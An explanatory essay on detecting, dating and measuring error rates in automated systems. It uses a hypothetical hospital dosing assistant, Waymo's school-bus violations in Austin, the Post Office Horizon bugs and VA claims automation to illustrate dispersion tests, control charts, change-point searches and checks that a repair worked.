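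Nearly all of this risk was still avoidable when the second ticket arrived. About eight errors went uncaught in the first ten days, with a 4% chance that at least one caused harm. About 151 more went uncaught over the other 190 days, with a 53% chance that at least one caused harm.

The manager didn't need to be sure of the higher rate to act. If she gave it even a 10% chance on day ten, that possibility alone added about 0.08 expected harms over the rest of the period, or one harm for every 13 hospitals in the same position. Reading 3,000 summaries would take a pharmacist 100 hours. Most hospitals would probably think that worthwhile for one system, but a hospital with dozens would have to choose which to check.

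Staff corrected the forty-one wrong doses before patients could follow them. The lack of injuries may have reassured people, but it shouldn't have, because it is no evidence that an uncaught wrong dose is harmless.

### How people react to near misses

Experiments suggest that this kind of reassurance is common. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied near misses, events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the sun's position happened to let the craft keep collecting data. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

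Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both well above the manager whose mission failed. The decisions were the same in all three versions, so participants judged the manager by the outcome.

Other experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a severe storm was likely. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on the chance of failure but withheld information about earlier near misses from one group. They reported in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article with Peter Madsen that three-quarters of those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

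Some of that confidence may be justified. If participants doubted the stated chance of failure, getting through earlier storms safely was a reason to lower their estimate of it. Three safe passages are about 3.4 times as likely if the chance of failure per storm is 10% as if it is 40%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that near misses make people bolder more strongly than the claim that all of the extra boldness is a mistake.

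The same researchers later found that people's reaction to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that had not happened, but more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that had almost happened, such as a storm that spared their house but dropped a tree on a neighbour's car.

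Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley also looked for this pattern outside the laboratory in American airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses without one. This makes it less likely that the effect exists only in invented scenarios. However, Dillon and Tinsley took part in all of these studies, so the studies are not independent replications.

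The findings suggest that the wording of a ticket at the hospital could matter. Writing "Patient would have taken ten times the prescribed dose" instead of "Dose corrected before discharge" presents the same event as a danger rather than a success, and might have led someone to look for other such events.

### Waymo and the Austin school buses

In Austin, Texas, people kept catching Waymo's self-driving vehicles illegally passing school buses, both before and after the company said it had repaired the fault. Every school bus there carries cameras, but the first violations were not discovered right away. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the school district's police had received no reports about Waymo from bus drivers. The district reviewed its footage because of the Atlanta incident and found violations going back to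 the first week of classes. If drivers reported none of the first 19, the chance that a driver would report any given violation was probably below about 15%.

The cameras are more likely to catch a violation, though they miss some too. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) describes how software sends suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard clips they don't consider offences. District police check the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. A real violation can be missed at any of these stages, so the number of citations is only a minimum for the number of violations.

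FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. The district's lawyers put the average at 1.5 a week in their letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one of the videos, a Waymo car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. In the letter, the lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating during school bus hours. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

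Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the updates were not working. But according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the company installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November. All 19 violations occurred by 14 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software, which weakens the district's evidence.

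The later violations are harder to explain this way. FOX 7 Austin listed four, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. These brought the district's total to 24, one more than Blad reported at the end of January. The NTSB mentions another incident on 14 January, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports one on 25 March.

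Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin counts are too small to confirm or refute this. Schools were probably open for five or six weeks between 17 November and mid-January, so the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight violations. The cameras recorded four or five. If the rate had not changed, the chance of recording five or fewer would still have been about 19%.

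There may also have been more than one fault, in which case fixing one would not necessarily have prevented the other violations. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour that it recalled, all for violations on or after 25 September. At least seven of Austin's 19 cases were therefore not among those 12, and some occurred before the faulty release had reached most cars. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that in the first publicised case, the Atlanta bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there. Even if true, that explanation gave no reason to expect a series of violations in another city.

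NHTSA said in November 2026 that most of the incidents came after the fix, but the period after the fix was also much longer, so the majority alone doesn't show whether the weekly rate fell. If NHTSA counted up to the start of its new query, there were about 13 school weeks before the fix was complete and about 35 after it. At an unchanged weekly rate, 73% of the incidents would have come in the later period. If the true share was 60%, the weekly rate had fallen by almost half. The later incidents do show that the fix failed to end the violations, and the regulator is right to ask why.

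Waymo's best evidence is its more recent statement to Reuters that it had received no citations since March. In Austin, that would cover about 20 school weeks. If the cameras and the citation process worked as before, the rule of three puts the rate there below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the autumn 2025 rate. But the claim is Waymo's own, and it covers only violations that led to a citation.

The comparison with human drivers is even less certain. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers do set a low standard. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before its work with BusPatrol, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue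 to illegally pass school buses*.

Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of those 7,000. If its cars made up 1% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, their violation rate was about a third of the average, and if they made up 0.1%, it was about three times the average. An assistant police chief instead compared Waymo with people who had received one citation, about 98% of whom, he said, did not receive a second. But Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, which meets far more buses than one person's car does. His figure is more useful as a reminder that a ticket can change how a person drives, whereas Waymo's cars change only when engineers find the fault.

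Most of this remains unsettled without the encounter counts that NHTSA requested from Waymo. The total number of incidents is also missing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, reports that NHTSA's filing marks both that total and the manufacturer's count as confidential.

### Known faults in the Post Office's Horizon system

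Even a complete count would not show whether a fault caused a particular event. The British courts faced this problem with Horizon, an accounting system without AI that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office held liable the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. About 550 people sued, many saying that the money had never been missing.

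The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* explains that the trial that ended in December 2019 dealt with Horizon's general reliability, including its "bugs, errors and defects". Fraser (2019) found in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times.

Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's own records. Its Known Error Log described faults to help support staff recognise them, and separate tickets recorded individual incidents. In 2006, one support specialist wrote that a fault named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk had existed for years and affected several branches most weeks. Support staff had recognised a recurring fault, while a subpostmaster who rang the helpline could see only one shortfall.

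Another fault shows how much a search can find when it starts from one caught case. In October 2015, a screen froze at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, and the system recorded an £8,000 cash transfer several times, leaving a discrepancy of £24,000. When Fujitsu searched its records for the same pattern, it found 112 possible occurrences at 88 branches over about five years. In most of them, someone had already corrected the accounts, but those corrections had not fixed the fault.

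The two sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the alleged bugs with the years in which branches experienced them.

Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, argued that such bugs were still unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. Horizon had produced roughly three million monthly branch accounts over its lifetime, and one known fault, the suspense account bug, had affected 14 branches. The chance that it had affected a particular branch in a particular month was therefore a few in a million. By this reasoning, Horizon would have needed more than 100,000 similar bugs for a given branch to be more likely than not to have been affected in a given month.

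Fraser rejected the argument, which depended on assumptions about how many bugs there were, how widespread the effects of each were and how reliably Fujitsu and the Post Office had repaired the accounts. He gave more weight to records of what had happened in actual branches. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, the claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), took the judgment as a lesson in the need for a realistic case and careful expert evidence. They were not neutral, having won the case, but the calculation also has weaknesses that anyone can check.

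Known bugs are caught cases, so a total based on them leaves out every bug that nobody recognised. Subpostmasters had trouble getting anyone to investigate whether the software was at fault. Worden did allow for unknown bugs, but nobody could calculate their number from the known ones without a good estimate of the catch probability.

The larger weakness is that the claimants were not a random sample of subpostmasters. Suppose 29 bugs each hit 14 different branches, 406 in all. If the 550 claimants were typical and had each run a branch for eight years, about seven of them would have been hit. But people sue because they have had a shortfall they can't explain. If a third of the subpostmasters at the 406 branches had joined the claim, about 135 claimants, or a quarter of the total, would have been hit, even though the bugs were just as rare.

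### What an average rate implies about one person

The average error rate of 0.1% is the chance that a summary picked at random from the hospital's 200,000 contains a wrong dose. That figure is misleading for a patient who returns three days after discharge with signs of an overdose, because the symptoms are evidence of a wrong dose.

Among such patients, the useful comparison is:

chance that an error was the cause = cases caused by errors ÷ similar cases from all causes

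Suppose that one of the 200 patients with a wrong dose returns with these signs, and that four of the 199,800 with a correct dose do too, because they misread the label or took a tablet twice. The chance that the assistant's error caused any given case is then 20%, which is 200 times the average error rate. If no patient with a correct dose had these signs, the chance would be 100%, however rare the errors were.

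Proving that the system made many errors doesn't prove that one of them harmed a particular patient either. With the figures above, four of the five patients' cases have some other explanation, even though 200 summaries were wrong. A hospital pharmacist can often find out whether a patient's summary was wrong by comparing it with the discharge order. If the summary is correct, the system's general error rate is irrelevant to whether that summary harmed the patient. If it is wrong, the hospital still has to establish whether the patient followed it.

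If the summary no longer exists, investigators can look for evidence that links the case to a known fault. They can check whether the faulty version was running that day, whether the patient took a drug that it often got wrong, and whether the size of the overdose fits the usual error. Each match raises the chance of an error above 20%, and a mismatch lowers it. For a shortfall at a post office, the equivalent evidence would be a duplicated transfer in the branch's transaction records.

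The High Court never tried the Horizon claimants' individual losses, because the parties settled shortly before Fraser published his judgment, but the criminal appeals had to consider individual cases. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 former subpostmasters whose prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data. It asked whether there was independent evidence that money had gone missing, and did not require each appellant to identify the bug responsible. Where Horizon's data was the only evidence of a loss, the system's known faults were a reason to doubt the conviction, even if nobody could now calculate the chance that one had affected that branch.

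## Whether the rate was steady

Checking whether a faulty version was running on a given day is useful only if investigators know when the fault began. They can't work that out from the hospital's average error rate of 0.1%. The log would contain 200 errors whether the assistant wrote one wrong dose a day for 200 days, or none for the first 100 days and then two a day for the next 100.

The date investigators give for the start of the errors determines how many patients the hospital warns. If they wrongly blamed an update made on day 120, the hospital would contact only patients discharged in the last 80 days and miss about 120 of the 200 wrong doses.

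| Pattern | What to suspect first | How far back to look |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rate | The original design or settings | To the first day of use, and at other customers |
| Sudden start | An update or a change of settings | To the change, with some margin |
| Drift | Slow changes in patients, orders or staff habits | To the first day of use |
| Burst | A temporary failure, such as a drug database going offline | The days around it, and any similar failure before |
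| Steady average with one bad group | Something particular to a ward, drug or document format | All of that group's outputs |

A fault can follow more than one of these patterns. Anthropic's routing fault began suddenly, at 0.8% of requests, then jumped more than three weeks later, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Someone who noticed only the jump would have started searching from too late a point in the logs.

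### Dating errors by when the system made them

Investigators need the date the assistant wrote each wrong dose, which can be long before anyone reported it. Suppose hospital staff take 30 days to report each error they catch. If investigators sorted the caught cases by report date, the cases would begin on day 31, as if an update had just introduced the fault. If they sorted them by summary date, the cases would stop at day 170, as if someone had fixed the fault, because staff would not yet have reported errors from the last 30 days.

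The date of the summary is still the right one to use. Investigators can leave out the last 30 days or wait for the late reports. This problem doesn't affect the 150 errors that pharmacists confirmed among the automated reader's flags, because the pharmacists read flags from the whole log and every summary has its own date.

### Counting errors in ten-day blocks

Suppose the investigators divide the 200 days into 20 blocks of ten days. The 150 confirmed errors average 7.5 per block, and the counts in order are 8, 5, 9, 7, 11, 6, 4, 8, 10, 7, 3, 10, 6, 9, 12, 7, 5, 8, 10 and 5. The fifteenth block has four times as many errors as the eleventh. If errors are rare and independent and occur at a steady rate, the variance of the counts should be about equal to their mean, so some blocks will differ this much by chance.

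The dispersion test compares the actual variation with the variation that chance would produce:

dispersion = sum over the blocks of (count − mean)² ÷ mean

For these counts the result is 113 ÷ 7.5, or 15.1. At a steady rate, it would average 19, the number of degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of blocks), and would exceed about 30.1 only 5% of the time. The hospital's 15.1 is well below that threshold, so the blocks show no sign of a change in the rate.

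The test can miss real changes because it ignores the order of the blocks. If the rate had doubled halfway through, from five confirmed errors per block to ten, the result would exceed 30.1 only about 70% of the time. Comparing the two halves would detect that doubling about 98% of the time, provided the investigators had a reason to choose the halfway point in advance.

A high result doesn't prove that the rate changed, either. One doctor's unusual orders might cause six errors in an afternoon. Busy months also produce more errors even when the rate is steady, so if volume varies, the investigators should replace the mean with the number of errors expected from each block's share of the summaries.

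The same test can reveal a group with a high error rate even when the overall rate is steady from one block to the next. Suppose ten hospital wards of equal size should each have 15 of the 150 confirmed errors, but one has 45 and the others have 11 or 12 each. The dispersion between wards is about 67, far above the 95% threshold of 16.9 for ten groups.

### Before and after an update

The vendor updated the assistant's model at the end of day 120. The log contains 88 confirmed errors from the 120 days before the update and 62 from the 80 days after it. The investigators can compare the two rates:

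rate ratio = (errors after ÷ summaries after) ÷ (errors before ÷ summaries before)

This is (62 ÷ 80,000) ÷ (88 ÷ 120,000), or 1.06, so the rate was 6% higher after the update. To get an approximate 95% interval, they multiply and divide the ratio by:

e^(1.96 × √(1 ÷ errors before + 1 ÷ errors after))

The interval runs from about 0.76 to 1.46, so the data are consistent with a fall of about a quarter, a rise of nearly half, or no change. The investigators can call the rate "steady" only in the sense that it did not fall or rise by more than these amounts.

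Further searching would not narrow the interval much. Even if they found all 200 wrong doses, 120 before the update and 80 after, the interval would run from about 0.75 to 1.33. To show that a 20% rise was more than chance, they would need about 480 errors, which is more than the assistant made.

The comparison also assumes that the automated reader was equally sensitive before and after the update. If its sensitivity had fallen from 75% to 60%, the real rate ratio would be 1.06 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.32. Reading all the flags removes false alarms, but it doesn't reveal the errors that the automated reader missed.

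### Control charts for rare errors

A control chart plots counts over time and marks limits outside which a count is unlikely to be due to chance. Factories usually set the limits at three standard deviations from the mean. For the hospital's ten-day blocks, the limits are 7.5 ± 3 × √7.5, so 16 errors in a block would raise an alarm. The lower limit is below zero, so even a block with no errors would not count as an improvement, although at a steady rate only about one block in 1,800 would have none.

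For rare errors, plotting the number of summaries between consecutive errors often works better. Confirmed errors are about 1,333 summaries apart on average, and the chance of a gap longer than x is about e^(−x ÷ 1,333). If the rate stayed steady, only about one gap in 740 would be longer than 8,800 summaries, or nearly nine days, so a gap that long would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

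A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting a modest rise that lasts. It adds up the excess errors from block to block, and starts again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

new total = old total + errors in the block − 10.8

The 10.8 is (15 − 7.5) ÷ ln(15 ÷ 7.5), based on the rise the hospital wants to detect, here a doubling from 7.5 to 15 errors per block. If the alarm sounds when the total passes 7, false alarms will be at least 128 blocks apart on average, or about three and a half years. After a real doubling, the alarm would typically sound within two or three blocks. With the hospital's counts, the total never exceeds 1.2.

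None of these charts would have alerted the hospital during the 200 days, because they detect departures from a normal level and the assistant had been making about one error a day since it was installed. A chart calibrated on the first month would have used that rate as its normal level.

### Searching for an unknown date

If investigators don't know of an update or other change to test, they can try every possible date and see where the rates before and after differ most. This is called a change-point search. For each date they can calculate a score:

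score = (errors before the date − errors expected before it) ÷ √(all errors × f × (1 − f))

Here f is the share of summaries written before the date, and the expected number is the total number of errors × f. For day 120, the score is (88 − 90) ÷ 6, or −0.33. If the investigators had chosen the date in advance, a score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

Testing many dates produces many more false alarms. Suppose someone tests all 19 boundaries between the ten-day blocks and keeps the most extreme score. Even at a steady rate, that score would pass 1.96 in roughly one log in three. Picking the sharpest jump on a graph and testing only that date causes the same problem, because picking it already involved comparing the dates.

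One remedy is to assign the 150 errors new dates at random, in proportion to each day's volume, rerun the whole search, and repeat this thousands of times. The real data are evidence of a change in the rate only if their most extreme score is more extreme than 95% of those from the random searches. For the 19 boundaries, this raises the threshold to about 2.9. The hospital's most extreme score is only 0.9, at the last boundary. Investigators can also limit the search to the dates of known updates, though they still have to allow for the number of updates they test.

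A successful search may give only a rough date for the change. If the rate had doubled halfway through the period, the best-fitting date could easily be a week or two off, and occasionally a month. A vendor may have made several changes in that time, so the investigators should examine all of them. They should also warn patients whose cases the system handled from somewhat before the estimated date onward.

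### Evidence errors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays benefits to veterans and their families, uses an automated system to decide some survivors' claims. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (VA OIG, 2026), by the department's inspector general, found errors that led to improper payments in at least 2% of an estimated 8,100 decisions that granted benefits. The payments dated from September 2023 to August 2024, according to *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026).

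VA OIG found similar errors in additional cases through November 2025, and warned that because the system applies predefined rules, the errors would recur until the VA corrected it. Such a rule fails in the same way on every claim of the same kind, so the error rate stays steady as long as the mix of claims does.

The history of the VA's disability claims is much harder to interpret. The department must help veterans gather evidence, and VA guidance calls a failure to make a reasonable effort a "duty-to-assist error". Examples include failing to obtain medical records or to request an examination the veteran needed. In December 2021 the department introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that collects records, scans them for keywords and writes a summary for the employee who decides the claim. It also orders an examination if it finds too little evidence.

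KSL carried an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, which found that recorded evidence errors rose from over 66,000 in fiscal 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. (The fiscal year begins on 1 October.) The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. Its published figures don't separate automated errors from human ones.

The VA detects these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision, usually by asking for a higher-level review, in which a more senior employee re-examines the claim. A VA spokesman attributed the rise to the number of denials under such review, which he said had quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026), written by a partner at a law firm that represents veterans, gives the VA's own counts of reviews.

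Keller reports in *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors* that the department received 3.15 million claims in fiscal 2026, 80% more than in 2022. That puts the 2022 total at about 1.75 million.

| | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded evidence errors | 66,000 | 329,000 | 5.0 times |
| Claims received | 1.75 million (2022) | 3.15 million | 1.8 times |
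| Higher-level reviews | 115,835 | 283,975 (2025) | 2.5 times |
| Share of reviews sent back | 23% | 35% | 1.5 times |

The spokesman's explanation probably accounts for a large part of the rise, but not all of it. The quadrupling he cites starts from 2020, when there were only 60,005 reviews, about half as many as in 2021. The growth in reviews also doesn't explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of them. Together, the two increases would multiply the errors by about 3.7. The rest of the rise could come from more reviews in 2026, or from reviewers recording more errors in each review.

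The larger share could mean that the original decisions got worse, that different veterans appealed, or that reviewers became stricter. Reviewers granted 17.9% of the claims they re-examined in 2021 and 24.2% in 2025. Hennings thinks this increase fits a growing willingness among reviewers to disagree with the first decision. Reviewers may also have become more willing to record evidence errors.

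Several other things changed while the tool was spreading. The PACT Act of August 2022 made millions more veterans eligible for toxic-exposure benefits, and may have brought in claims that need more evidence. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that the department hired 7,300 claims processors to prepare for the new claims, then lost 2,400 under the Trump administration. Employees described heavy pressure to decide claims quickly. The share of claims denied rose from 35% in fiscal 2024 to 39% in early fiscal 2026, which gave more veterans a reason to appeal.

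To explain the whole rise by itself, the tool would have had to add about 35 recorded errors for every 100 claims it handled. Recorded errors rose from about 3.8 per 100 claims to 10.4, assuming claim volume in 2021 was similar to 2022. By April 2026 the tool was handling up to 50,000 decisions a month, or about a fifth of all claims. The calculation is rough, because a claim can contain several errors and many of those recorded in 2026 date from earlier years, but it suggests that automation was at most one cause among several.

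There is better evidence that the tool can contribute. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), an audit of the tool's work on high blood pressure claims, found 37% of the evidence summaries deficient in one sample of 30 and 57% in another. It also notes that staff must still search the records themselves, so when the tool overlooks a document and a hurried employee doesn't look for it, both have failed. The audit covered one condition at an early stage, so its percentages can't be applied to all claims in 2026.

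The VA also checks a random sample of claims, so the results don't depend on who appeals. NOTUS reports that the share of sampled claims without errors rose from about 79% in 2024 to about 83%, while use of the tool was growing. If that is right, accuracy did not fall after 2024. But the Veterans Benefits Administration's *Detailed Claims Data* gives the quality programme's margin of error as 5%. If that means five points either way on each national figure, a four-point change could be chance. A director in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that the VA uses a limited checklist and that her office finds more errors.

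To separate these explanations, investigators would first have to assign each error to the date of the original decision. A former Marine in The Beam's report filed his claim in November 2024, and in January 2026 he was posting about the errors a reviewer had found. Those errors may well date from fiscal 2025 but appear in the 2026 count.

They could then compare offices with and without the tool, since it spread gradually to more offices and conditions. Suppose evidence errors rise from 20 to 30 per 100 knee claims at an office that starts using it for knee injuries, and from 20 to 27 at offices still without it. The tool probably accounts for about three of the ten extra errors, and something that affected every office accounts for the other seven. The claims should come from a random sample that includes decisions nobody appealed. Reviewers should also re-read some decisions from 2021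 without knowing their dates, to check whether the standard has changed.

### Showing that a repair worked

A fall in errors after a repair can also be due to chance. The hospital's fifteenth block had 12 confirmed errors and the sixteenth had seven. A manager who rewrote the assistant's instructions between the two blocks would have seen errors fall by 42%, even if the new instructions had no effect. People tend to make repairs after errors have been unusually frequent, so some improvement is likely even if the repair doesn't work.

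The hospital can instead check a random sample of summaries written after the repair. By the rule of three, finding no errors in about 3,000 puts the rate below 0.1%. If the checkers catch only a fifth of errors, they need about 15,000:

outputs needed with no error found ≈ 3 ÷ (rate to rule out × share of errors caught)

Staff catch about a fifth of wrong doses in ordinary use, so at 1,000 summaries a day, the hospital would need 15 days without a complaint. If reports take 30 days to arrive, it would have to wait 45 days in all. It would also have to make sure staff were still looking, because people who have heard a fault is fixed may stop checking for it.

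Even then, the hospital would have shown only that the rate was below its old level of 0.1%. Showing a tenfold fall, to below 0.01%, would require checking about 30,000 summaries and finding no errors, or 150,000 if the checkers catch a fifth of errors.

A good repair can also fail the smaller test. If the new rate is 0.01%, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one error 26% of the time. The hospital could decide beforehand to allow one error and read about 4,750 summaries, which also puts the rate below 0.1%. A repair that achieved the 0.01% rate would then pass about 92% of the time. The calculation no longer holds if the hospital reads 3,000, finds an error and only then decides to allow one.

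The hospital can also run the stored inputs behind the 150 confirmed errors through the repaired version. If all 150 doses are correct, at most about 2% of similar inputs should still produce an error. But engineers may have adjusted the repair to suit those cases, and a change that corrects insulin doses could introduce errors in blood thinner doses. The sample of new summaries should therefore cover every drug, including those the assistant used to get right.
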